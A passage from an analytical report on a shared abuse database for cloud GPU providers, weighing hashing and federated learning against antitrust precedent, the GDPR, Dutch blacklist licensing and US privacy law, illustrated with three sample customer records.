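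Nobody can run a good hash function backward, but a thief who steals the code can guess the number. The thief hashes 000-000-0000, then 000-000-0001, and so on, until a result matches the stolen code. According to *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020), a million Nvidia gaming cards can compute about 5,700 trillion hashes a second with SHA-256, a common hash function, which is about 5.7 billion per card. One card would reach the fictional number, guess 1,234,567,891, in about a fifth of a second and could try every ten-digit number in under two seconds.

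There are many more possible email addresses, but a thief needs to try only the likely ones. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) describes how researchers took 10.4 million addresses from an earlier data breach, looked them up on eight social networks and generated further addresses from friends' names. The same lists would work for guessing hashed addresses. Directors' names are even easier to guess. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), a study for Australia's statistics bureau, notes that fewer than 400,000 surnames are in use there and a computer can hash them all in seconds.

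Adding a long secret key to each identifier before hashing it stops outsiders from guessing the identifier. With a 256-bit key, the million gaming cards would need more than 10^53 years to try every possible key. But members' codes match only if they all use the same key, so a dishonest employee at any member, or a hacker who broke into one, could still try every phone number. A central service could keep the key and compute codes for members, with a limit on the number of requests. The limit would have to be strict, because people can also guess through a live service. In 2012, researchers tried a range of 10 million US phone numbers on WhatsApp and found 21,095 active accounts in two and a half hours.

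Hashing also gives similar inputs unrelated codes, as it would for "Ostrel Data Ltd" and "Ostrel Data Limited". Members would therefore have to write every identifier in the same format, and they would lose the similar-name matching that MATCH offers.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim suggested for comparing customer lists, could also check a single applicant against another provider's flags. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) gives a minimal version, in which each side has one number. Applied to an applicant's phone number *x* and a flagged number *y*, it works like this:

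1. The next provider encrypts *x* and sends it to the filing provider. The encryption allows arithmetic on the number without decrypting it.
2. The filing provider subtracts *y* and multiplies the result by a secret random number *r*, which gives an encrypted version of *r* × (*x* − *y*).
3. The next provider decrypts the answer. Zero means that the numbers match. Any other answer reveals nothing useful about *y*, because only the filing provider knows *r*.

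The filing provider never learns which number the next provider asked about, an advantage over an ordinary direct query. But the next provider learns only that there is a match, and would still have to ask why the filing provider flagged the customer.

The method also depends on honest inputs. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) points out that a dishonest participant could enter every possible value, which for phone numbers would reveal the other side's whole list. The proposed remedy is to verify each side's entries first. Cloud providers could, for example, allow a search only after the applicant had confirmed the phone number with a texted code.

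### Federated learning

Federated learning can help providers recognize kinds of abuse they have not seen themselves. In the 2020 study of malicious web links that Kelly and Saade cite, the improvement reached 27% in some cases, well above the average.

Newer tests on payment fraud found larger gains. In a second Swift trial, a shared model trained on ten million artificial transactions was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) simulated five banks, each with 200,000 payments and different kinds of fraud. It measured the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of fraud caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Models trained at a single bank averaged 0.643, the federated model scored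 0.903, and a model trained on all the data in one place scored 0.925. Banks also became good at detecting kinds of fraud missing from their own data. *HybridFL* (Khan, ten Thij and colleagues, 2026) also came close to the result for pooled data, by combining one party's transaction records with banks' account data.

These results are encouraging but probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The fraud in Roth and colleagues' test followed fixed rules, whereas real criminals adapt. The simulated banks were also all honest and had equal amounts of data. Nvidia took part in the study, and the test used its software. Swift plans a second phase with real transactions.

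Even a perfect version would have no entry for Ostrel that a provider could look up. Training on Record B would slightly change the model's numerical settings so that it gave higher risk scores to accounts resembling Ostrel's. If Ostrel's director applied elsewhere with a new laptop and a clean card, the score might be low. The model might also give a high score to an innocent customer with similar habits.

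Stronger privacy protection makes the model even less useful for recognizing individuals. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. In Roth and colleagues' test, moderate protection lowered the F1 score from 0.920 to 0.879, and much stronger protection lowered it to 0.791.

For small signups, a shared model might even help honest applicants such as Tarnwick, if genuine start-ups in other providers' data often had mismatched details.

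Ordinary federated learning also does little about activity split among companies, because each member still examines only its own fragment. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (Panth and Nigam, 2026) describes laundering across a dozen banks, for example. Singapore is trying a more direct approach, similar to that of TMNL in the Netherlands. Five banks there are pooling transaction data so that AI models can find patterns across the banks, and the central bank will begin a design study in early 2027, according to *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* (Chiang, 2026).

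### Theft and false entries

A central register would be attractive to thieves because the identifiers that work best for matching are also the hardest for honest people to replace. After a leak, Tarnwick's founder could change an email address but not a date of birth. Attackers could also learn which of their identities members had flagged and which they could still use. They might get in through the member with the weakest security instead of through the register.

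The operator could limit the damage by storing only keyed codes, reason codes, grades and expiry dates, and leaving the evidence with the filing provider. It could also log and limit searches, and delete expired entries instead of just hiding them.

False entries are harder to prevent. A dishonest member, or a hacker using a member's login, could file a grade 3 record against a competitor's customer. The operator could require a second employee to approve each grade 3 entry and check samples against the evidence. But an outsider could also cause a false entry without breaking into anything, by filling in a signup form in Tarnwick's name with a mismatched card and a distant connection. The provider's software, working correctly, would then produce Record R. Sharing grade 1 records under a company's name therefore seems a bad idea, though providers might still share the device or card details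 from the application.

In federated learning, false training data from one member could teach the shared model to ignore a particular kind of abuse. Kelly and Saade suggest testing the model with simulated attacks and watermarking members' contributions so that the consortium could trace a bad one, but they leave open how to prevent such poisoning. Roth and colleagues did not test for poisoning. Secure aggregation, a common privacy measure that Google Cloud describes in Swift's design, may make it harder to detect because the server can generally combine members' updates without seeing each one. The operator of a register can delete a false entry once someone finds it, but members of a federated scheme might have to retrain the model from an earlier version.

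## Antitrust limits on sharing and on joint refusals

Compute providers compete for customers, so antitrust law applies to any database they run together. Whether the database is legal depends heavily on whether the providers only exchange facts or also agree on how to respond to them. A provider might, for example, tell its competitors that it banned Ostrel Data because of attacks from its account. US courts have mostly allowed competitors to exchange facts like this about customers, provided that each company then decides for itself whether to serve them. If the competitors also promised one another not to serve Ostrel, they would create a group boycott (an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone). Some group boycotts are illegal whatever the reasons for them.

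### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A plaintiff must prove that the defendants had an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained trade. The agreement can be unwritten or unspoken. A company that acts alone cannot violate Section 1, whatever its motive, so a provider that decides on its own to ban Ostrel is safe under it.

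Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up markets, as illegal per se, which means they presume harm and don't consider justifications. They judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market, usually by showing that the defendants had market power there. The defendants can then point to benefits, such as less fraud, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefits. Plaintiffs usually fail at the first step, so the choice of test often decides the case. A successful plaintiff recovers three times its losses.

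### Lumber wholesalers and cement buyers

In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court considered confidential lists that associations of lumber retailers sent to their members. The lists named wholesalers who had sold directly to consumers, which the retailers regarded as poaching. The associations asked members to report such sales in detail, including the railroad car number.

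The associations pointed out that members had never agreed to stop buying from the listed wholesalers and that nobody punished those who continued. The Court inferred a conspiracy anyway, because the obvious purpose of the lists was to make retailers withhold their business, and the lists affected even retailers who had no quarrel with the wholesaler. A single retailer could stop buying from a wholesaler it resented, but could not circulate a report to turn other retailers against that wholesaler.

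Eleven years later, in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association et al. v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a scheme in which an association of 19 companies also circulated customers' names. Builders could reserve all the cement for a project at a maximum price and pay only for what they took. Some reserved the full amount from several manufacturers, then claimed more than the project needed, especially when prices were rising. A manufacturer could not see the duplicate contracts in its own files, much as a cloud provider cannot see a customer's applications to other providers.

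Members reported these contracts to the association, which sent inspectors to the building sites. In 1920 the association found 1,392 padded contracts, with more than 3.5 million surplus barrels in total. Manufacturers cut 978 of these contracts by a total of about 2 million barrels. The association also circulated monthly lists of customers who were at least two months behind on payments. The lists gave the amounts owed and any explanation, such as a disputed bill, but no comments.

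The Court found no violation, with three justices dissenting. The information helped sellers prevent fraud, and they were free to ignore it. It did not matter that most would ordinarily act on it. Members also seem to have made their own choices, since they left about 30% of the padded contracts alone.

The cases seem to differ mainly in why a name went on the list. The lumber wholesalers had competed with the retailers, while the cement buyers had claimed deliveries they had no right to. A cloud database would therefore be safest if its reason codes covered only fraud and abuse. A code for customers who resell capacity too cheaply would make it resemble the lumber lists. A code for customers who train competing AI models against a provider's terms would also be risky, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as computing power.

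### Attaching a rule to the list

Sharing can also become illegal because of what members must do with the information. In *United States v. First National Pictures* (1930), the U.S. Supreme Court examined a scheme among distributors that controlled 98% of the film distribution business. Some theater owners were transferring their theaters to escape contracts to show films, much as a banned cloud customer might return under a new company name. Local committees put theaters that changed hands on a "credit information list" and marked the suspicious transfers.

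Members could not sign a contract with a listed theater for ten days. After that, they could sign only if the new owner paid any deposit the committee had set, up to $1,000. Members that broke the rules faced suspension or expulsion. The Court relied on the lumber case in holding that the arrangement illegally coerced the new owners.

Cloud providers could easily make the same mistake with good intentions. Any provider can decide on its own to hold a flagged applicant's GPU quota at zero or ask for payment in advance, and both are mild, sensible responses. But an agreement that every member will take either step would resemble the film distributors' scheme.

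### When a boycott is illegal outright

Later decisions narrowed the per se rule. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers had expelled a member without explanation or a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as illegal per se. The boycotts it had condemned that way were generally attempts to harm a competitor by cutting it off from suppliers or customers. The boycotting firms were often dominant and could not plausibly claim to make the market more efficient. The rule of reason applied unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive control of something that retailers needed to compete. In a 1986 case about dentists, the Court added that the per se rule generally applied to powerful firms that boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor.

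An agreement to refuse Ostrel does not fit that description well. Ostrel does not compete with the providers, and they gain only a reduction in abuse by refusing it. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and Ostrel would struggle to show that the refusal had harmed the market as a whole. The legal risk would be much higher if the providers refused a reseller or an AI developer that competed with them, especially if the largest cloud providers took part.

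The Court also held in the 1985 case that expelling a member without procedural protections is not illegal per se, and that providing them does not make a per se violation lawful. An appeals process for flagged customers would therefore not settle the antitrust question, though it would be valuable for other reasons.

Good motives would not protect a joint refusal either. In 1941 the Supreme Court condemned a guild of dress designers that boycotted shops selling copies of their designs, and held that the boycott would have been illegal even if the copying was also illegal. In 1978 it rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would lead to unsafe buildings, because defendants cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. Providers could still argue that keeping hackers off their machines improves their service, which is an ordinary business benefit.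 They would find it harder to defend an agreement to refuse lawful customers whose AI research they consider dangerous.

### Lenders who compared notes

If members of a cloud database made no promises to each other, a refused customer would have to persuade a court to infer an agreement. The federal appeals court decision in *Burtch v. Milberg Factors, Inc.* (Third Circuit, 2011) shows how hard this has become. Factory 2-U, a discount clothing chain with more than 200 stores, depended on factors, finance companies that take on the risk of a shop not paying its suppliers. The factors cut its credit, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2004. The chain's bankruptcy trustee sued them, alleging secret weekly meetings and at least 27 phone calls, and later added 33 more calls. He alleged that the factors had told each other their credit limits for the chain and whether they would decline its orders.

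The court held that competitors may exchange information about a customer's creditworthiness, and even about future credit decisions, as long as they do not agree on how to act on it. It also noted that the factors had acted differently. In April 2003, for example, one was allegedly declining all of the chain's orders while two others still extended some credit.

Identical decisions alone do not prove an agreement. A plaintiff also needs facts that suggest coordination, such as assurances of common action or conduct against a company's own interest. A factoring company that stops lending to a failing shop is protecting itself, and so is a provider that refuses a customer with a record of attacks. That defense is weaker if ten providers with spare GPUs all turn away Quillmere Lab, which pays its bills, within a day of reading the same record. The lab could argue that each provider gave up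 revenue it would have accepted if acting alone. The November 2026 export rule would help providers in cases about Chinese ownership, because it gives each large data center its own legal reason to refuse.

The ruling binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, and the judges decided only whether the trustee had alleged enough for the case to continue. A plaintiff would have a much stronger complaint with a single email in which one provider promised another that it would refuse a customer.

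These cases still leave room for an effective database. The earlier calculation assumed that providers would refuse 98% of flagged applicants. That rate can be lawful if each provider decides separately, but members cannot lawfully agree with each other to reach it.

### The European credit register

The European Court of Justice, in *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006), considered a register in which Spanish lenders planned to record customers' debts and missed payments. A consumer association argued that it could lead to boycotts of certain borrowers. The Court held that such a register does not, in principle, restrict competition if it meets three conditions:

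1. The market is not highly concentrated. When there are only a few sellers, shared information can help them anticipate each other's moves and collude.
2. Members cannot tell which lender supplied an entry, since that could reveal a competitor's market position or strategy.
3. All lenders can join and use the register on equal terms. Otherwise those left out would have to judge risks with less information.

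The Court also held that nobody could infer a boycott from the register's existence alone, because each lender could still be expected to decide independently. It thought the register might help new lenders enter the market by reducing the advantage established lenders had from knowing their own customers. If a register failed a condition, a national court would have to examine its effects and could still allow it if its benefits to consumers and the economy were large enough.

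Whether the cloud market is highly concentrated depends on how one defines the market. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon had about 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. The three largest companies contribute 29² + 20² + 13² = 1,410, and the many smaller providers would add perhaps 150 at most. The total is below 1,800, the level above which US agencies class a market as highly concentrated under their 2023 merger guidelines.

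Concentration can differ by country. In 2025 the UK's competition authority estimated that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British cloud spending, which implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 1,800 before counting other providers. A market limited to orders for thousands of the newest GPUs in one region might be even more concentrated, although CoreWeave and other specialists compete there and have probably gained share since then. A European database would therefore be easier to defend for small accounts than for the large orders that worry governments most.

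The anonymity condition is hard to meet because a sales team investigating a match needs the filing provider's evidence, and the sample records for Ostrel and the others name that provider. An operator could replace the name with a code and pass questions and answers between the two companies. But if only three or four companies can fill a large order, members may guess which one filed the entry.

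### What the US agencies have said

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal antitrust law. Their reassuring statement on sharing cyber-threat information, which Egan and Heim cited, dates from April 2014, and they do not appear to have withdrawn it. They reasoned that such information, like a malware signature, reveals little about prices or output. That reasoning applies better to the attack evidence in Ostrel's record than to notes about a customer's owners or funding.

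Their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000 and withdrawn in December 2024, included what the law firm Pillsbury describes as "antitrust safety zones", intended to make enforcement more predictable. One zone generally covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. Amazon alone would have been too large for it, but a group of small GPU providers might have qualified. The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they no longer considered them reliable for modern markets, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. They issued no replacement and told companies to consult the statutes and case law, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*. Opinions from 1914 and 1925 therefore still matter to a provider's lawyers.

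On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. The FTC suggested data sharing and conditional dealing with competitors as possible topics, and both would matter to a customer database. Comments closed on April 24, according to DLA Piper (2026). The agencies were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and it seems not to have appeared by early December.

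AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow AI development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). An agreement to limit what companies develop is far more drastic than a fraud database, so cloud providers can infer little from this reaction about how officials would view theirs. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

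Providers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. In 2000 it gave a favorable letter to an electricity research institute that wanted to share cybersecurity information. A favorable letter would not stop a customer who was refused service from suing.

### The three sample records

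Ostrel's record carries the least antitrust risk. It concerns attacks on other companies, staff have confirmed the evidence, and any provider would have its own reason to refuse the account. Requiring members to refuse every customer with a grade 3 record would add little, since nearly all would refuse anyway, and it would give a plaintiff proof of an agreement.

Like the cement association's list of late payers, Quillmere's record contains true facts about a customer who may have a good explanation. The association listed disputes alongside debts, and the lab's record should likewise show that the provider left its existing account open. The reason code "Large request, unexplained" is enough. The provider should keep the number of GPUs requested in its own files, because competitors could learn from it about demand that the provider had not met. An agreement to turn the lab away would be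 the hardest of the three to defend, since nobody has found that the lab did anything wrong.

Sharing Tarnwick Vision's record does not violate antitrust law just because the evidence against the company is weak. The greater risk is in how members' software responds to the record. If members all bought the same screening product and left it set to refuse every match, Tarnwick could argue that they had in effect adopted a common rule. US courts have disagreed about a similar argument in cases about landlords and hotels that used the same pricing software. Tarnwick might also find it easier than Ostrel to show harm to competition, because the large clouds sell their own image recognition services and could be shutting out a rival.

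### Designing for lower risk

It matters most that each member decides independently whether to serve a flagged customer. The database's charter should let members accept any flagged customer without penalty and without explaining themselves to the others. A clause promising independence would not be enough by itself, since the lumber retailers were also formally free to deal with anyone. Each member should also write its own policy on matches, and staff who discuss a case should not tell each other what they will do about the applicant. The cement association had a lawyer at every meeting to keep the discussion within legal limits.

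Members should also keep prices and volumes out of the entries, including what the customer paid, how many GPUs it wanted and when its contract ends. The cement makers shared some prices, and the Court allowed it. But in 1969, as the Third Circuit recounts, the Court found a violation among box manufacturers that had only a casual understanding that they would exchange price information. They made about 90% of shipments in their area. Cloud providers would therefore take a legal risk by adding up what several of them have sold to one customer, which they would need to do to catch an order split among them. Cryptographic methods could reduce the risk by revealing only whether the total exceeds a threshold.

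Open membership protects smaller providers. If chip suppliers or regulators came to expect providers to use the database, exclusion could cripple a small GPU company. The database might then count as essential to competition, which could bring back the per se rule under the 1985 decision. Members can still require reasonable security and staff training, as long as the requirements are the same for everyone and small companies can meet them in practice.

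An operator with no cloud business of its own could hide which providers filed entries, reject entries that fall outside the agreed reason codes and check whether members were flagging rivals. Using such an operator would not make an illegal agreement legal, since the lumber retailers also worked through associations and their agreement was still illegal. The operator would also have to keep members' searches confidential, because competitors who saw a provider search for a company that wants thousands of GPUs would learn that the provider was trying to win its business.

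## Data-protection and privacy limits

A database that satisfies antitrust law may still break privacy law, which limits what members may record about people and often requires members to notify them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the most detailed rules. It covers providers based in the EU and foreign providers that offer services to people in the EU, so the large American clouds must follow it for their European customers. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. US federal law gives companies more freedom to share customer records with each other, but much less to share them with the government.

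### Whose data a record contains

The GDPR protects people, not companies. It doesn't cover Ostrel Data's name and company number, but it does cover the director's name, as well as the email address, card, laptop and login addresses if they could be traced to a person. In 2025 the European Court of Justice confirmed that the names and contact details of people who represent a company are personal data. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2022), also counts a sole trader's business data as personal if they point to an individual.

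A database containing only company names and registration numbers would avoid most of the GDPR, but the identifiers that are harder for a flagged customer to replace are mostly personal data.

Scrambling the identifiers would probably do little to take the shared data outside data-protection law. The Court held in September 2025 that coded data might not count as personal for a recipient that cannot realistically identify the people described. But members of a cloud scheme would compare the codes with an applicant's phone number or card, so they would know from a match whom the entry concerned.

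### A legal basis for sharing

Companies need a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent would be a poor one for a shared database, because a customer could refuse or withdraw it. A legal duty counts only if it comes from EU or national law, so a data center in Frankfurt could not rely on the US export rule of November 2026. That leaves "legitimate interests", which has three tests:

1. The provider or another company has a lawful and specific interest in sharing.
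2. Sharing is necessary, because no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the person do not outweigh the interest in sharing.

The GDPR's preamble names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, so the first test should be easy to pass for stolen cards and attacks. The other two depend on the record. Tarnwick Vision's probably fails the second, since the next provider's software would detect the mismatched details anyway. Quillmere Lab's is doubtful because the next provider can ask the lab who is paying, though it would not learn that the lab had already avoided the question once. Ostrel's record has the best chance, because only the first provider holds the traffic logs and the attacks harmed other people. Its director may be innocent, so the entry should say that the director's role is unconfirmed.

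### Criminal-offense data

Article 10 of the GDPR further restricts data on criminal convictions and offenses, which companies may process only under official control, or where EU or national law allows it with suitable safeguards. The rule can apply without a conviction. Dutch courts ask whether the facts are concrete enough for a criminal court to find that an offense took place, according to *Besluit inzake de vergunningaanvraag voor de verwerking volgens het Protocol*, a 2021 licensing decision by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

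By that standard, the record on Ostrel probably contains criminal data, at least about anyone the logs identify. The best-supported of the three records is therefore subject to the strictest rules. The records on Tarnwick and Quillmere fall short of the standard, but they may not be safer to share. In a 2019 case, the Dutch regulator reasoned that a database built to exchange information about fraud has no lawful use for mere assumptions of fraud. The operators of a cloud scheme could answer that members use its weaker entries only as a reason to ask further questions, but they would have to write that limit into the scheme's rules and enforce it.

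Each EU country decides which private uses of criminal data to allow, so a scheme that is legal in one may be illegal in another. British law, which still follows the GDPR closely, has a specific provision for members of anti-fraud organizations.

### How the Netherlands licenses blacklists

A Dutch company may keep its own blacklist without a permit, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Creating a blacklist*. But it needs a license from the regulator to share criminal data with other companies. The regulator must find that sharing is necessary for a weighty interest of those companies and that safeguards prevent disproportionate harm to privacy. Staatsblad's *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (2026), a law in force since September, removed court-ordered bans for nuisance behavior from the definition of criminal data.

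The main licensed scheme belongs to banks, insurers and other lenders. By August 2021 the regulator was licensing more than 160 of them, as PONT Data&Privacy's *Authorization for financial institutions to share info on fraud* (2021) reported. Each firm keeps a register of incidents, with the details of every case. A second register, linked to the first, holds only the identifying details of people and companies that the firm wants others to know about. A check works like this:

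1. An employee enters an applicant's details and learns only whether there is a match.
2. An authorized colleague confirms that the entry concerns the same person.
3. The firm's security department asks its counterpart at the firm that filed the entry for an explanation.
4. The security department advises the employee, who might accept the applicant, set conditions or decline.
5. Only after reading this advice may the firm take the entry into account.

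A firm should file an entry only if it could prove the conduct in court, and it must weigh the effect on the person each time. Entries normally last up to eight years. The regulator called that a long time but accepted it because firms have to justify both the entry and how long it lasts. The regulator also relied on a guarantee that no entry can deprive anyone of a basic bank account or basic health insurance.

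The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens license ran for five years from April 2021 and covered only processing in the Netherlands, because it rested on a Dutch exception to Article 10. The Nederlandse Vereniging van Banken's *Protocol Incidentenwaarschuwingssysteem Financiële Instellingen* (2026), a new version of the scheme's rules, keeps the same structure and national scope. No central body controls the data, and companies that operate the search software act on the members' instructions.

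**A refused application.** The 2019 case, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit inzake de vergunningaanvraag voor de verwerking van gegevens van strafrechtelijke aard*, concerned a foundation that ran a national fraud help desk. It collected reports from the public on 13 kinds of fraud and wanted to let participants check bank account numbers against them. The regulator refused for several reasons:

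- The database covered every sector and placed no limits on who could join. A social housing landlord could have turned away tenants because of an entry.
- The help desk did not define the "reasonable suspicion" that led to an investigation, and it automatically stored new reports about people already in the system.
- It kept established cases for eight years without justifying the period, and did not review them if a court acquitted the person.
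- It did not tell people that it had listed them, so a malicious but convincing report could harm someone who never found out.

A cloud scheme would compare well with the help desk in some respects. It would serve one industry, and people need rented GPUs less than they need a home. Companies outside finance can also get approval. The regulator has accepted rules for sharing data between ports and airports about people involved in drug crime there, according to Security Management's *Privacywaakhond akkoord met protocol om criminaliteit te weren uit havens*.

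Geographic limits would be harder to meet. The regulator favors narrow areas, but customers can rent GPUs from anywhere, so a shared database would have to cross borders to be of much use. Adding members from other industries would also be difficult, because Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' guidance document *Handreiking cross-sectorale gegevensdeling tussen private partijen* allows private blacklists across sectors only in very exceptional cases. Its example of a possible exception is money launderers who always go to a notary, then a bank, then an estate agent.

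Comparing activity, as US agencies recommended in September 2026, could raise the same problem. If the Dutch regulator regarded model developers, cloud platforms and resellers as separate sectors, these companies would need evidence of a similar chain. Distillation campaigns might provide that evidence, but a stolen card used to mine cryptocurrency would not.

### Telling customers about an entry

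Providers must tell applicants at signup how their data will be used and who may receive it. A general notice that the provider shares abuse records with other compute providers would not alert any particular suspect. Under Article 14, members and operators that obtain someone's data from another company must separately tell that person, within a month at the latest, that they have it and where it came from. They are exempt if doing so would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the processing.

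This exception has to balance fairness to the customer against secrecy during an investigation. The two conflict little when a provider refuses or bans a customer, because the customer already knows the outcome. A notice would let Tarnwick's founder explain the Canadian card, and would tell Ostrel little that it had not already guessed.

Quillmere also knows that its provider has doubts, since the provider refused its request and asked about its funding. An honest lab that learned other companies can see those doubts might answer the questions, but a front might apply under another name. The exception fits best when a provider is secretly investigating a customer, but the reason for silence ends when the investigation does. A sensible rule would require the provider to record why it is delaying notice, set a date to review the decision, and tell the customer afterwards. The Dutch banks already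 have to record their reasons when they exchange case details for an investigation without informing the person.

People can also ask for a copy of their data and for its source and recipients. This is hard to reconcile with the European antitrust condition that members should not learn which competitor filed an entry. The operator could tell the customer who filed it without telling the other members, though the customer might then reveal the filer's name.

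People can ask for corrections, object to the processing and, in some cases, demand erasure. In 2023 the European Court of Justice held that German credit agencies could not keep records of completed insolvency proceedings for longer than the public register did. The register deleted them after six months, but the agencies had kept them for three years. A cloud database that copied a name from a government list should probably delete it when the government does.

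### Automated refusals and SCHUFA

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may still make such decisions when a contract requires it, when the law allows it or when the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to review it.

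The European Court of Justice read Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a lender a woman's credit score, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but not how the factors were weighted. It argued that the lender made the decision and SCHUFA only supplied information. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people could not have obtained an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender did not know how the score was reached.

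A cloud database that gave members risk scores would be in SCHUFA's position if members nearly always followed the scores. The earlier calculation assumed that members would refuse 98% of flagged applicants, which looks a lot like strong reliance. A court might apply the same reasoning to a plain match, even though a match is not a score. Employee review would help only if the employee had the time and authority to disagree, and sometimes did.

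Tarnwick's record is the most open to challenge of the three under Article 22, because no employee looked at the application. But the article protects people, and the applicant was a company. The refusal of eight GPUs may also not count as a significant effect on its founder while other providers will rent them. That argument is weaker if the refusal is shared, since the founder might then be unable to rent from any member.

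The Court has also strengthened the right to an explanation. In a 2025 case, a phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could ask for an intelligible account of how the system had used the data to reach its result. Such an account might be hard to produce for a federated model.

### Sending records abroad

Letting a provider in Singapore search entries about people in the EU would mean sending personal data abroad. The GDPR allows this freely only for countries whose laws the European Commission considers adequate, and Singapore and Malaysia are not among them. US companies qualify if they join the Data Privacy Framework, which an EU court upheld in September 2025 in a ruling that the challenger appealed. Providers elsewhere can sign the Commission's standard contracts, but they must also check whether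 local law would undermine those contracts.

The usual objection to transferring European customer data to the United States is that US agencies could access it. ITIF predicted that the EU would act against compulsory US customer checks because European regulators already doubt that American clouds can protect data from those agencies. A private scheme with no government agencies as members would be easier to defend. It could also reduce the risk by keeping European entries in Europe and telling foreign searchers only whether there is a match, although even that reveals something about a person.

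| GDPR test | R: Tarnwick Vision | S: Quillmere Lab | B: Ostrel Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests | Probably fails on necessity | Doubtful | Probably passes |
| Criminal-offense data | Probably not | Probably not | Probably, so national law must allow it |
| Notice | Easy, the applicant knows of the refusal | Might warn a front | Easy, the customer knows of the ban |
| Automated decision | Possible, software acted alone | No, staff decided | No, staff decided |
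| Transfer abroad | Needs a legal route | Needs a legal route | Needs a legal route, and a national license may not extend abroad |

### Customer records under US law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Stored Communications Act of 1986 applies to companies that offer communication, storage or computer processing services to the public. It probably covers companies that rent out GPUs. The Act distinguishes the contents of communications from records about the customer, such as names, payment details and login addresses. A provider may not disclose contents to anyone unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent.

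The act lets providers give customer records to "any person other than a governmental entity", so a provider could give another company Ostrel's card details, login times and reason for termination. The safest evidence to share would be connection logs, without the files on Ostrel's machines or the text of intercepted messages. But if a provider's privacy policy rules out sharing, the FTC could treat sharing a record as a deceptive practice. Some state privacy laws also add duties.

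A provider needs legal process or another exception, such as consent or an emergency that threatens someone's life, before it can give customer records to the government. ITIF objected to the reporting duties in the 2024 proposal on these grounds. The same problem would arise if a government agency ran a shared database or had a login to it, because each new entry could count as a disclosure to the government. Direct tips between companies would avoid this problem.

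### When a provider acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, but it does not restrict a company that examines its own systems unless the company is acting as the government's agent. Courts commonly ask whether officials knew of and encouraged the search, and whether the company meant to help law enforcement or serve its own purposes. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that providers may count as government agents if they have no independent purpose for monitoring customers. A provider that looks for stolen cards clearly has an independent purpose.

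Cloud providers that check customers because the law requires it might count as government agents under the Fourth Amendment. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated private railroads that way when they tested employees for drugs under federal rules, and a court might see the ownership checks required by the November 2026 rule similarly. But people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company, a principle known as the third-party doctrine. Lu thinks this may leave usage figures unprotected, while encrypted content may still be protected. A shared database needs only customers' details and conduct, so it should be less open to a Fourth Amendment challenge than one that held their content. Many of the customers who worry officials are also foreigners abroad, whom the amendment generally does not protect.

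The database's operator could also count as part of the government. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that this was true of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a private nonprofit that receives reports of child abuse material from online services. Federal law gave the center special duties and powers, and the government provided most of its funding. The center had opened an email that the service provider had not read, so the Fourth Amendment applied to the search.

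This supports Kelly and Saade's advice to keep agencies out of a consortium's standing membership. If a court found a violation, it could exclude the evidence from a criminal trial, but providers could still refuse the customer.

### When a shared database becomes a consumer reporting agency

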